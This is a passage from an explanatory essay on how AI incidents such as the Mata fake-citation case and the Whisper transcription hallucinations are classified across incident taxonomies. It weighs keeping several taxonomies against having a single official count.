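| **Labels under other schemes** | MIT 3.1, assigned by software |

A researcher can derive most of the labels for Mata from this record. NIST's "confabulation" comes from the defect field, Li and colleagues' two failures come from the next two fields, and AIAAIC's financial loss comes from the first harm listed. The researcher can also use the record to answer questions that none of the labels can, such as how many people lost money because of invented citations. The record correctly lists Schwartz both as someone who failed and as someone harmed.

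Classifying an incident in separate fields still requires judgement. Someone might argue that a fine is a deserved penalty and not a harm, or that Mata's own prospects were already poor because he had sued too late. But an editor can remove one entry without changing the rest, whereas removing a single label such as "financial loss" would leave the whole incident unclassified.

Much less of the same form could be filled in for the Whisper study. The recordings make the defect clear and the failure is hallucination, but the harm fields would contain only potential harms, which depend on who used the transcripts and for what. An accurate record would list the person harmed as "unknown" rather than name every patient whose doctor uses the software. The AI Incident Database's entry on hospitals names patients and medical practitioners as harmed, although its description mentions only allegedly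 invented text and no patient who suffered because of it.

### The case for several taxonomies

The AI Incident Database deliberately hosts several taxonomies, although separate fields could feed a single official one. Its *List of taxonomies* describes them as providing "views into the data". Outside organisations contribute the taxonomies and remain responsible for them.

One argument for this arrangement is that people consult a database for different reasons. An insurer reading about Mata is interested in the fine, a developer in the cases the model invented, and a bar association in the lawyer's failure to check them. Each needs a different label, and none of those labels is wrong. Another argument is that reasonable people may classify the same incident differently, as the database's founders assumed. A single taxonomy would let its makers settle such disagreements for everyone.

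Combining taxonomies can also fill gaps in each. According to the MIT AI Risk Repository's *How is AI harming us?*, the MIT AI Incident Tracker combines MIT's risk categories with a severity rating based on CSET's harm taxonomy. A record can therefore show both that a chatbot gave false information and that someone lost money, which neither scheme shows as well alone.

In practice, the database lists only the MIT taxonomy for Mata, Holmen and both Whisper entries, so readers can't use it to compare how different taxonomies label them. CSET applied its taxonomy only from June 2022 to June 2024, before news of the hospital transcripts and Holmen's complaint appeared.

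The stronger objection is that law and official statistics need a single answer. A regulator needs one definition of an incident to decide whether a company met a reporting deadline. A government that publishes the annual number of AI incidents involving misinformation needs to give one figure, not a range from one to ten. Sidhu and colleagues accept that legal definitions need a single answer, but not that taxonomies do.

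The two positions are compatible if the single answer comes from a fixed rule and the record keeps everything else. Death statistics work this way. A doctor can enter several conditions on a death certificate, and international coding rules then select one underlying cause for the published totals. Researchers can still study the other conditions.

The choice of rule would greatly affect counts of AI incidents. If a statistics office counted each incident under its most serious actual harm, Mata would count as a financial loss, but Walters and the Whisper study would be left out because neither has a proven harm. To measure how often AI systems invent things, the office would need a second series based on the defect in the output. All three cases would appear in that series.
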